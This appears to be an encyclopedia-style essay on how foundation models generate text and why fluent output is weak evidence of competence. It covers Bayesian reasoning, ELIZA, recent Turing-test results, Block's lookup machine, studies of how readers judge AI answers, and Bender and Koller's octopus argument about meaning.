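# Foundation models and their documented limitations: hallucination, brittleness and the case against reading competence from fluent output

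## What foundation models are and how they produce text

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which writes the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models produce grammatical, orderly prose on almost any subject, but some of it is false. Linguists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much the quality of the writing reveals about a model's abilities. Part of their disagreement is about how the models produce text.

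### Predicting the next token

The technical meaning of "language model" is narrower than the everyday one, which is the assistant people chat with. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the best-known critique of these systems, uses nearly the same definition.

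Strictly, the units are tokens: words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, while a twelve-word German example in the textbook breaks into 27. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary that might come next. Those probabilities also fix the probability of a whole text, by the chain rule of probability, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) set out in an earlier draft of the book:

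$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The equation is exact, but the factors are hard to estimate. Counting how often passages occur doesn't work, because most long passages have never occurred before, even on the entire web. Older models used only the last few words. To predict what follows "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", the simplest of them used only the word "beautifully". A modern model computes its estimate from the whole context, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

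A language model generates text by repeatedly sampling from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. In a simplified version of the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 selects "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 selects "the", and so on. If the draw is 0.30, the software adds "all" to the text and runs the model again on the longer string. The model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The probability that the original text continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, compared with about 0.07 for "all your". The process repeats until the model generates a token that marks the end of the response. A setting called temperature controls how often the software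 selects less probable tokens.

No step in this loop compares the sentence with the facts. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, illustrates this with two prompts. A good model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The operation is the same in both cases, although the first continuation is true of the world and the second only of a novel. The loop alone doesn't show whether the network internally represents that difference. Each chosen token also becomes input for the next prediction, so an early mistake is part of the context for everything that follows.

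### From base model to reasoning model

The network that computes these probabilities consists of layers of simple units connected by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion of them. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, updates the internal representation of each token using information from the other tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention lets the model connect "it" with "class".

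The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the weights start out random and the network predicts nothing useful. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token in running text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. Pretraining repeats this an enormous number of times. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model of that name, describes a pretraining collection of 6 trillion tokens.

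Predicting the next word well takes a good deal of information. Jurafsky and Martin point out that facts about flowers help a system complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", and that arithmetic helps it complete "The square root of 4 is". They add that a model trained on many sentences in which "The professor said that" precedes "he" may come to associate professors with men. In pretraining, a model learns whatever regularities lower its prediction error, including unwanted ones.

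Pretraining yields a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Its usefulness is limited because it may continue a prompt with plausible text instead of doing what the prompt asks. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one early base model in OpenAI's GPT series produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced "The small dog crossed the road."

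Post-training turns this engine into something that answers. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three steps:

1. In instruction tuning, developers continue the training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The model still predicts tokens, but only those of the response.
2. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and further training raises the probability of the preferred one.
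3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

The second step rewards what raters prefer, which isn't always what is true. The textbook adapts an example from a real dataset, in which the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. Raters preferred a response that includes the false claim that all processed foods sold in bottles in the US are called "smoothies" to one that said only "Yes."

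The third training step is especially useful for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each generated token joins the context, so the model can use the written steps in later predictions. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so there must be a way to check it. Mathematics is the standard case because its answers can be checked.

How far several criticisms apply depends on how much fine-tuning changes a model. Shanahan holds that fine-tuning leaves the basic description intact, and that the question put to the model is still which words are likely to come next. Jurafsky and Martin likewise write that answering a question or following an instruction is "all just predicting tokens". Millière and Buckner agree about the training but warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and so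 cannot reason, because developers trained it to predict tokens. They argue that this inference ignores post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

Millière and Buckner have the stronger argument here. A post-trained model still turns a sequence of tokens into a distribution, and the sampling loop is unchanged. But post-training shifts the probabilities towards answers that raters liked and, in a reasoning model, answers that passed a check, so they no longer estimate how a web page would continue. Objections based on the statistics of the training corpus therefore apply far better to a base model than to a reasoning model, while post-training does much less to weaken objections based on the lack of any contact with the world outside text. Experiments also need to distinguish between kinds of model, because a failure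 in one kind need not appear in another. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, separates "base" models from "instruct" models, which have been through post-training.

### Tools

Many systems now use other programs in addition to the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin define an agent as a language model that can act by calling such programs. This requires only a small technical change. Developers add actions, such as a search or a calculation, to what the model can generate. When an action appears in the output, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context.

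In their example, the model has to find out what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was designed to work with. The model generates a search for "Apple Remote", and the result mentions a program called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no matching page, only a list of similar titles. The model then generates a search for "Front Row (software)", which returns a page containing the answer, the function keys on a keyboard.

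*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as a remedy for outdated knowledge, imprecise computation and shallow multi-step reasoning. Early systems learned to use tools by imitating demonstrations, while more recent ones learn which tool to call and when through reinforcement learning.

The tools differ in how much they guarantee. A calculator gives the right answer if the model sends it the right sum, even when the model itself is bad at arithmetic. Running a program shows whether it works on the cases tried. A search result helps only if the page is accurate and the model's answer follows it. The strictest tool is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. A proof that passes is correct no matter how the system found it, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is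 the one the mathematicians wanted to prove.

### The model and the product

A language model does nothing on its own. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes it as a function that returns a distribution, and ChatGPT as an application built around it. To make even a simple chatbot, developers wrap the model in two loops. One samples tokens until a reply is complete, and the other alternates between the user's messages and the replies.

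They also supply text that the user never sees. Shanahan's earlier paper uses the example of asking which country is south of Rwanda. A base model given only this question might not continue with an answer, because a question followed immediately by its answer, with nothing to show a change of speaker, is fairly unusual in print. Scripted dialogue is common, so the software puts a passage before the question that presents a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, with a couple of sample answers. This makes "Burundi is south of Rwanda" a likely continuation. Current products do something similar with a system prompt, a hidden first instruction. The one for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long.

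Commercial names can also obscure the difference between a model and a product. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, with limits added to Fable for general use. One product can also use several models. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version, explains that many questions on cybersecurity and biology go automatically to less capable models when safeguards flag them. Someone who judges Fable 5.2 by its reply to such a question may therefore be judging a different model. And when a chatbot gets a recent fact right, the fact may have come from a search it had just run rather than from the model's weights.

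### Where the term "foundation model" comes from

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. They defined it as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They considered "language model" too narrow because researchers were already applying similar methods to images, speech and protein sequences. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) recall weeks of debate and a tournament among candidate names. The alternatives included "inframodel" and "pluripotent model". They chose "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished and others build on it. They avoided "foundational" because it would have suggested that the models supply the basic principles of AI.

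The Stanford report sums up the significance of these models in two words, *emergence* and *homogenization*. Emergence means that behaviour arises from training without anyone constructing it explicitly. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, could take on a new task from a description in its prompt. Its developers had not specifically trained it to do so, and nobody had anticipated the ability from its predecessor GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Homogenization means that many applications depend on the same few models, so an improvement or a defect in one model affects everything built on it. The combination is awkward because abilities that nobody designed can't be looked up in a specification, and a wrong estimate of what one model can do carries over into every product that depends on it.

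The term "foundation model" drew criticism immediately. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told Emerging Tech Brew (2021) that it was "an attempt at erasure" because anyone searching for the new term would miss the existing criticism of large language models, including the dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Bommasani and Liang acknowledged this risk but replied that the term makes the existing criticisms more important, since a flaw in a foundation matters more than a flaw in one building.

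### What the strongest systems do, and the question they raise

As of late 2026, the strongest systems carry out long pieces of technical work. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can run engineering projects for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are other instances that work on parts of the job. With tools, it scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. They still make confident errors. Among the remaining limitations, Jurafsky and Martin's draft of August 2026 lists that models are often wrong, make up people and facts, and use words like "definitely" even when the claim is mistaken.

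A foundation model can produce a correct proof and an invented fact in equally good prose. Bender's (2026) encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* holds that today's chatbots fundamentally manipulate only linguistic form, and that readers supply the mind they seem to find behind it. Millière and Buckner accept performance as evidence of an underlying ability, but think a closer test can overturn that evidence. Both views imply that readers can't take good writing at face value, but they disagree about what, if anything, further evidence could establish.

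## Fluency as evidence of competence

The inference from good writing to understanding has a simple structure:

1. When people speak fluently and aptly about a subject, they almost always understand it.
2. The model writes fluently and aptly about the subject.
3. Therefore the model understands the subject.

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that people's everyday sentences draw on their knowledge, reasoning and goals, so listeners have good reason to treat speech as a guide to the speaker's mind. They call applying this habit to machines the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, gives a version from March 2026: language models produce fluent language, people associate fluent language with intelligence, and so, "the argument goes, LLMs are intelligent."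 Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the parrot metaphor, calls this "an error in logic".

Fluency does not prove that a chatbot understands, because a rule that fluent people understand what they say doesn't automatically cover things that aren't people. A loudspeaker can produce excellent cello music, but nobody concludes that it can play the cello. Most people who are impressed by a chatbot instead treat its fluency as evidence of understanding, the way a wet street is evidence of rain. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the system would be to produce fluent text if it did not understand.

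### The inference in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that a system has some competence, such as a basic understanding of heart disease, and let $F$ be the observation that it writes a fluent and apt paragraph on the subject. Then

$$P(C\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F\mid C)\,P(C)+P(F\mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}$$

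Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts out undecided, with $P(C)=0.5$, and that a competent writer produces such a paragraph 95% of the time.

If the writer is a person, $P(F\mid\neg C)$ is small. Someone who knows nothing about heart disease might recite a memorised paragraph, but this is rare, so let the value be 0.02. The probability of competence then rises to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.010), or about 98%.

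Now suppose the writer is a system trained to imitate text. Its training favours paragraphs that look like those of competent writers, whether or not the system is competent. If an incompetent system has a 0.90 chance of producing such a paragraph, the probability that the writer is competent is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.450), or about 51%. This is barely above the starting estimate of 50%, although the same paragraph would have nearly settled the question for a human writer.

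Reading ten such paragraphs would raise the probability to only 63% even if each were independent evidence, and they aren't independent, because the same training produced them all. The calculation doesn't support scepticism either, since a reader who starts at 10% or 90% ends close to where they started. Two people can therefore read the same transcript and disagree completely about the system that wrote it, each reporting little more than what they already believed.

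The obvious objection to the figure of 0.90 is that no system could write aptly about heart disease in reply to thousands of different questions without having learned something about it. Whether this objection holds depends on what "aptly" means. If it means with a confident tone and the right vocabulary, 0.90 may even be too low, but the figure should be far lower if it means correctly answering questions that nobody has answered in print.

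A system that guesses on ten multiple-choice questions with four options each gets all ten right about once in a million attempts, while one with a 90% chance of getting each question right does so in about 35% of attempts. A perfect score therefore favours competence over guessing by about 370,000 to one. But a system without the ability being tested could also get a perfect score if it saw the questions in training or relied on a shortcut, a pattern that happens to give the right answers. Disputes about what a model's output proves are largely about what else could have produced it.

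### ELIZA

We know exactly how one early program, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), produced its replies. It imitated a psychiatrist using a small set of tricks, and Block describes how they worked in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so a user who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" got a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Another rule swapped pronouns, which turned "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" The program also stored sentences that contained words such as "my". If a later remark had no keyword, ELIZA could ask whether it had anything to do with the stored sentence. When all of this failed, the program used stock lines, including "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?"

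A version of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot, fits into about two hundred lines of code, and nothing in it represents fathers, fear or agreement. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

ELIZA seemed competent largely because it played a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist can reasonably respond to any remark about a patient's father by asking more about him, so almost any reply in this style is apt, and the probability of fluent output without competence, $P(F\mid\neg C)$, is close to 1. Block adds that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. They could expose the keyword search by choosing questions that a psychiatrist would have answered differently.

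### The imitation game and its results

Alan Turing proposed a test called the imitation game in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. The machine passes if the judge can't tell. Block thought that judges could wrongly reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style, or wrongly accept a mindless one because people are gullible.

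Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, have run the best-known recent versions of the Turing test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test with only two parties, a judge and one unseen partner. Judges took GPT-4 with its best prompt for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for actual humans. ELIZA reached 22%, slightly more than GPT-3.5 at 20%.

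Their later study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), used Turing's three-party design. Each judge held two simultaneous five-minute text conversations, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then had to pick the human. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment on two groups, university students and paid online participants. Some models received a persona prompt telling them to act like a young, introverted person who uses internet slang. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time.

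| System | Persona prompt | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people it competed against, and Llama was about level with them. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that PNAS published the study in May 2026 and that GPT-5 has also passed a version of the test. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project, which ran 72,191 such tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. It covered conversation as well as tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours.

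These results are weak evidence of competence. GPT-4.5 had the same weights, and so the same knowledge, with and without the persona, yet a paragraph of instructions doubled its pass rate. GPT-4o can write software and explain tax law, but it did slightly worse than a keyword program from the 1960s, which no one would expect on a test of knowledge. Judges in the 2023 study based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones credits the models' success to their human-like "tone, directness, humor and fallibility", though a test of intelligence would not normally reward fallibility.

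### A machine that looks up every reply

A defender of Turing could answer that five minutes is too short and the judges are too easily pleased. In his paper, Block tries to show that no amount of conversation would be enough to establish intelligence. He argues against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

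Block imagines a well-funded team that writes down every conversation two parties could type in an hour and keeps those in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. The list is finite because a person can type only finitely many strings in an hour. The team might base the replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say. They record the list on tape and attach a simple search device. When the judge types a sentence, the device finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the device finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence from one of them.

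Block describes a machine that replies sensibly to everything for an hour, and a team could in principle build one for any other length of time. He says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which produces brilliant games even if the man hardly knows how to play.

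One objection is that such a machine couldn't exist. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the tape needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that such a definition fails if an unintelligent thing could conceivably satisfy it.

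Another objection is that judging a system by its insides is prejudice against anything built differently from people. Block replies by imagining Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but have quite different psychological mechanisms. He writes that refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism", and his own argument rules out only one kind of mechanism.

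Block is right that behaviour can't define intelligence, but his argument carries less weight against using behaviour as evidence. A machine that can't exist makes no practical contribution to $P(F\mid\neg C)$. Such a machine can't be producing a chatbot's replies either, since Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, far fewer than Block's count of single sentences, let alone conversations. Models do memorise passages, but Mahowald and colleagues cite an analysis in which most of the sequences of five or more words that GPT-2 produced were new. Language models therefore use some method that is more compact than a list of replies and extends to cases that nobody wrote down.

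A compact machine can still lack understanding. Block also describes a smaller machine that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He suspects it might do as well as most people, who get bored in long tests, misread questions and ramble. Mechanisms that combine stored text and tricks in this way are the realistic alternatives to competence as an explanation of fluent output.

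### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues argue that using language well and thinking well are separate abilities in people, and they distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. If the two abilities were one, worries about mixed mechanisms would have little force, because anything fluent would also think well. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. English speakers use it when they choose a plural verb in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", although the nearest noun is singular. It also covers oddities such as "a beautiful five days in New York", which is fine even though "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It requires reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it develops, and a sense of what other people think and want.

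Part of their evidence comes from brain imaging. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences. It does not respond this way when the same people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or listen to music. The rest comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language, typically after a stroke. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations.

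Aphasia cases are often cited against inferring competence from fluency, but they show thought without language, whereas the worry about chatbots is language without thought. The imaging results are more relevant because two abilities that use different mechanisms could in principle each occur without the other. This evidence doesn't make fluency a bad guide to competence in healthy adults, who nearly always have both. It also doesn't settle how language models are organised, a question that *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines.

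In the models that Mahowald and colleagues reviewed, formal competence in English was close to human level, but functional competence was patchy. On a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", one model scored 86% against a human baseline of 89%, after training on roughly as much language as a child might hear. Models could handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble drawing inferences from it, such as that if the syntax has improved, the semantics has too.

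That review covered models up to about GPT-4, and its assessment of their functional skills is out of date. Its explanation of where those skills come from has held up better. Models learned grammar from next-word prediction alone, but they often needed specialised training or outside tools to reason and to be factually reliable. Developers have since provided both on a very large scale, and the resulting systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

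If anything, this makes good prose less informative about models. According to Mahowald and colleagues, models reached substantial formal competence at around the scale of GPT-2, in 2019, and then plateaued at a high level. Because weak and strong systems share this competence, it can't help anyone tell them apart.

### What readers take from an explanation

The Bayesian argument predicts that readers who judge answers by how they sound will do only slightly better than chance at spotting the wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) with 301 participants, who saw questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered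 trivia questions.

Steyvers and colleagues used a statistic called AUC to measure how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal probabilities were therefore a fairly useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but the explanations gave readers little of that information.

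In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the third kind.

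The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and on the multiple-choice questions they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

The study supports only limited conclusions about current systems because the models are old and the researchers deliberately chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to better performance would look overconfident on such a set. Their poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is harder to explain this way, since people can still rate right answers above wrong ones when the questions are harder.

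Participants responded sensibly to phrases like "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues tried matching the system's wording to its internal confidence. They simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Calibration and discrimination improved, but participants' final answers did not, presumably because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one.

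Retrieved passages, like machine-written explanations, can make people overconfident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who judged claims unaided with people who had retrieved passages, model explanations or both. Unaided people were unsure of their judgments. Those with help had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong, and retrieved passages made them more confident than explanations did.

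In *A moral Turing test*, participants were less likely to agree with justifications for moral and other choices when they believed an AI had written them, regardless of the actual author. Labelling text as AI-written can therefore lower readers' trust, while good prose raises it, but neither shows whether the answer is right.

### Performance, competence and other minds

Bad output can mislead people about a system's competence as much as good output can. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence and performance to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

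Psychologists have learned to take seriously the possibility that poor performance hides knowledge, because they study subjects who can't explain themselves. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But in puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall and that their clumsiness had hidden this knowledge.

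A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language (ASL). He learned some words and short phrases but never learned ASL syntax.

Firestone's machine examples come from image recognition. One network confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes a "crossword puzzle", an answer that is less absurd than it looks because the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such images with a few labels from the same list, the participants tended to choose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. But similar networks also failed to learn whether two shapes were the same or different, and Firestone could find nothing comparable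 to excuse that failure.

The same caution applies to language models. A reasoning model that has to answer in one word loses the written steps it normally relies on, so a mistake is weak evidence about what it can do with them. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Suppose a system without the competence fails a test 90% of the time. If a competent system would fail only 2% of the time, one failure lowers an undecided reader's estimate of the probability that the system is competent from 50% to about 2%. If an awkward format makes even competent systems fail 40% of the time, the same failure lowers the estimate only to about 31%.

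The critic's standard of comparison also matters. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's word for scoring animals and machines against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, a critic who counts a model's errors in long division should find out how many errors people make.

Refusing to draw any conclusions from behaviour because of these warnings would rule out far too much, since nobody observes another person's understanding directly and what people say and do is most of the evidence for it. The usual reply is that other people have similar brains and learned to speak in similar ways, which makes their words more trustworthy than a machine's. This is a good reason to think $P(F\mid\neg C)$ is low for people, and so to treat the same paragraph differently when a model wrote it. But similarity can't replace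 behaviour as evidence, because an examiner who wants to know which of two students understands thermodynamics still has to ask them questions, even though both have human brains.

Giving a model's fluency less weight as evidence of competence therefore requires a specific reason, and the model's training provides one. Developers trained it to produce text that resembles competent writing, so its answers would have the tone, grammar and general shape of an expert's whether or not the model was competent. This reason doesn't apply to a working program for a new task or a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem, because resembling earlier text isn't enough to produce either.

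## Can meaning be learned from text alone? The octopus argument

A model trained to resemble competent writers may sound competent without being so. In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defend the stronger claim that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, however much of it there is. They were answering researchers who described models like BERT and GPT-2, the leading ones at the time, as understanding language.

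### Form, meaning and understanding

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and describe two such relations.

One of them involves communicative intents. An intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as getting someone to open a window. If $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of intents, then meaning is a set of pairs:

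$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Each pair $(e,i)$ joins an expression to an intent that it can evoke. To understand an expression is to recover $i$ from $e$.

The other relation links expressions to their conventional or "standing" meanings, which stay the same across contexts. If $S$ is the set of standing meanings, a language such as English supplies a relation $C\subseteq E\times S$. Bender and Koller don't choose between theories of what standing meanings are. They require only that these meanings have interpretations, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

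In conversation, a speaker chooses an expression whose standing meaning suits their intent, and the listener infers that intent from the expression and what they know about the situation and the speaker. For example, someone who hears that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon" has to infer that the photographer wanted a pose with one hand inside the coat.

Intents need not concern physical objects. Bender and Koller allow for intents about bank accounts, file systems and purely hypothetical worlds.

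### The octopus and the Java program

In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate uninhabited islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't observe either island, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and learns to predict how B will answer each of A's messages. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

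Small talk goes well because it is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and couldn't build the device. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar things, so O sends that. A may well accept this reply, but only because she assumes that whoever sends English sentences means something by them, and so supplies the meaning herself.

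Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think O would have failed here if A had lived long enough to notice the deception. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Helping with the bear takes reasoning and invention as well as a grasp of meaning, so Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs, and then ask it to execute a program. Java is a convenient example because the meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the other case, developers train a model on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing to connect the two, and then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

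Bender and Koller agree that these tests are absurdly unfair. Their point is that what makes them unfair is a gap in the training data. The argument behind all the examples has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone carries too little information about that relation for a learner to recover it.
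4. Therefore a language model can't learn meaning.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) treats the conclusion as true by definition, since Bender and Koller define understanding as requiring more than form. But the definition isn't enough by itself, because people often learn about things that their data don't contain. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of gravity, which scientists can infer from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Human thought about the world produced text in a similar way. The argument therefore rests mainly on the premise that form carries too little information to allow a similar inference from text to meaning.

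### What the octopus could write today

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversation test. This prediction has held up poorly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that by 2023 models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult.

These models had an advantage over the octopus, which had only overheard two people chatting. They learned from web text, which is full of building instructions and advice about bears. Bender and Koller hold that the quantity of text is irrelevant to their argument. More text may not help a system learn meaning, but it lets the system keep up a conversation for much longer.

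They expected O to fail because people constantly say new things, so O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This is a good objection to Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply, but a weaker one to a system that can generalise.

The argument can also be made without the prediction. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that a claim about what models can't learn in principle doesn't by itself imply how well they will do on tasks carried out entirely in language. Bender and Koller reason this way about translation. Some models had begun to translate after training on separate texts in two languages, without any examples of translated sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if such models ever became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, that would mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

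A defender could say the same about advice on bears, but the more tasks a system can do without meaning, the less we can infer about its abilities from the absence of meaning. The argument no longer helps someone who needs to know whether a model's catapult instructions work.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the idea that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no visible referent, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even a postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

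According to conceptual role theory, which Piantadosi and Hill favour, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can still use $f=m\cdot a$ because it specifies how force, mass and acceleration are related. On this theory, a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered already has part of the meaning of "stamp". To find out how much of a meaning a model has, researchers would need to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data alone wouldn't be enough to show this.

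The examples weaken the octopus story more than they weaken Bender and Koller's definition, because the definition is about intents, and people can have intents concerning justice or imaginary accordions. Bender and Koller also accept that neural networks capture similarities in meaning, but call this only a weak reflection of meaning itself.

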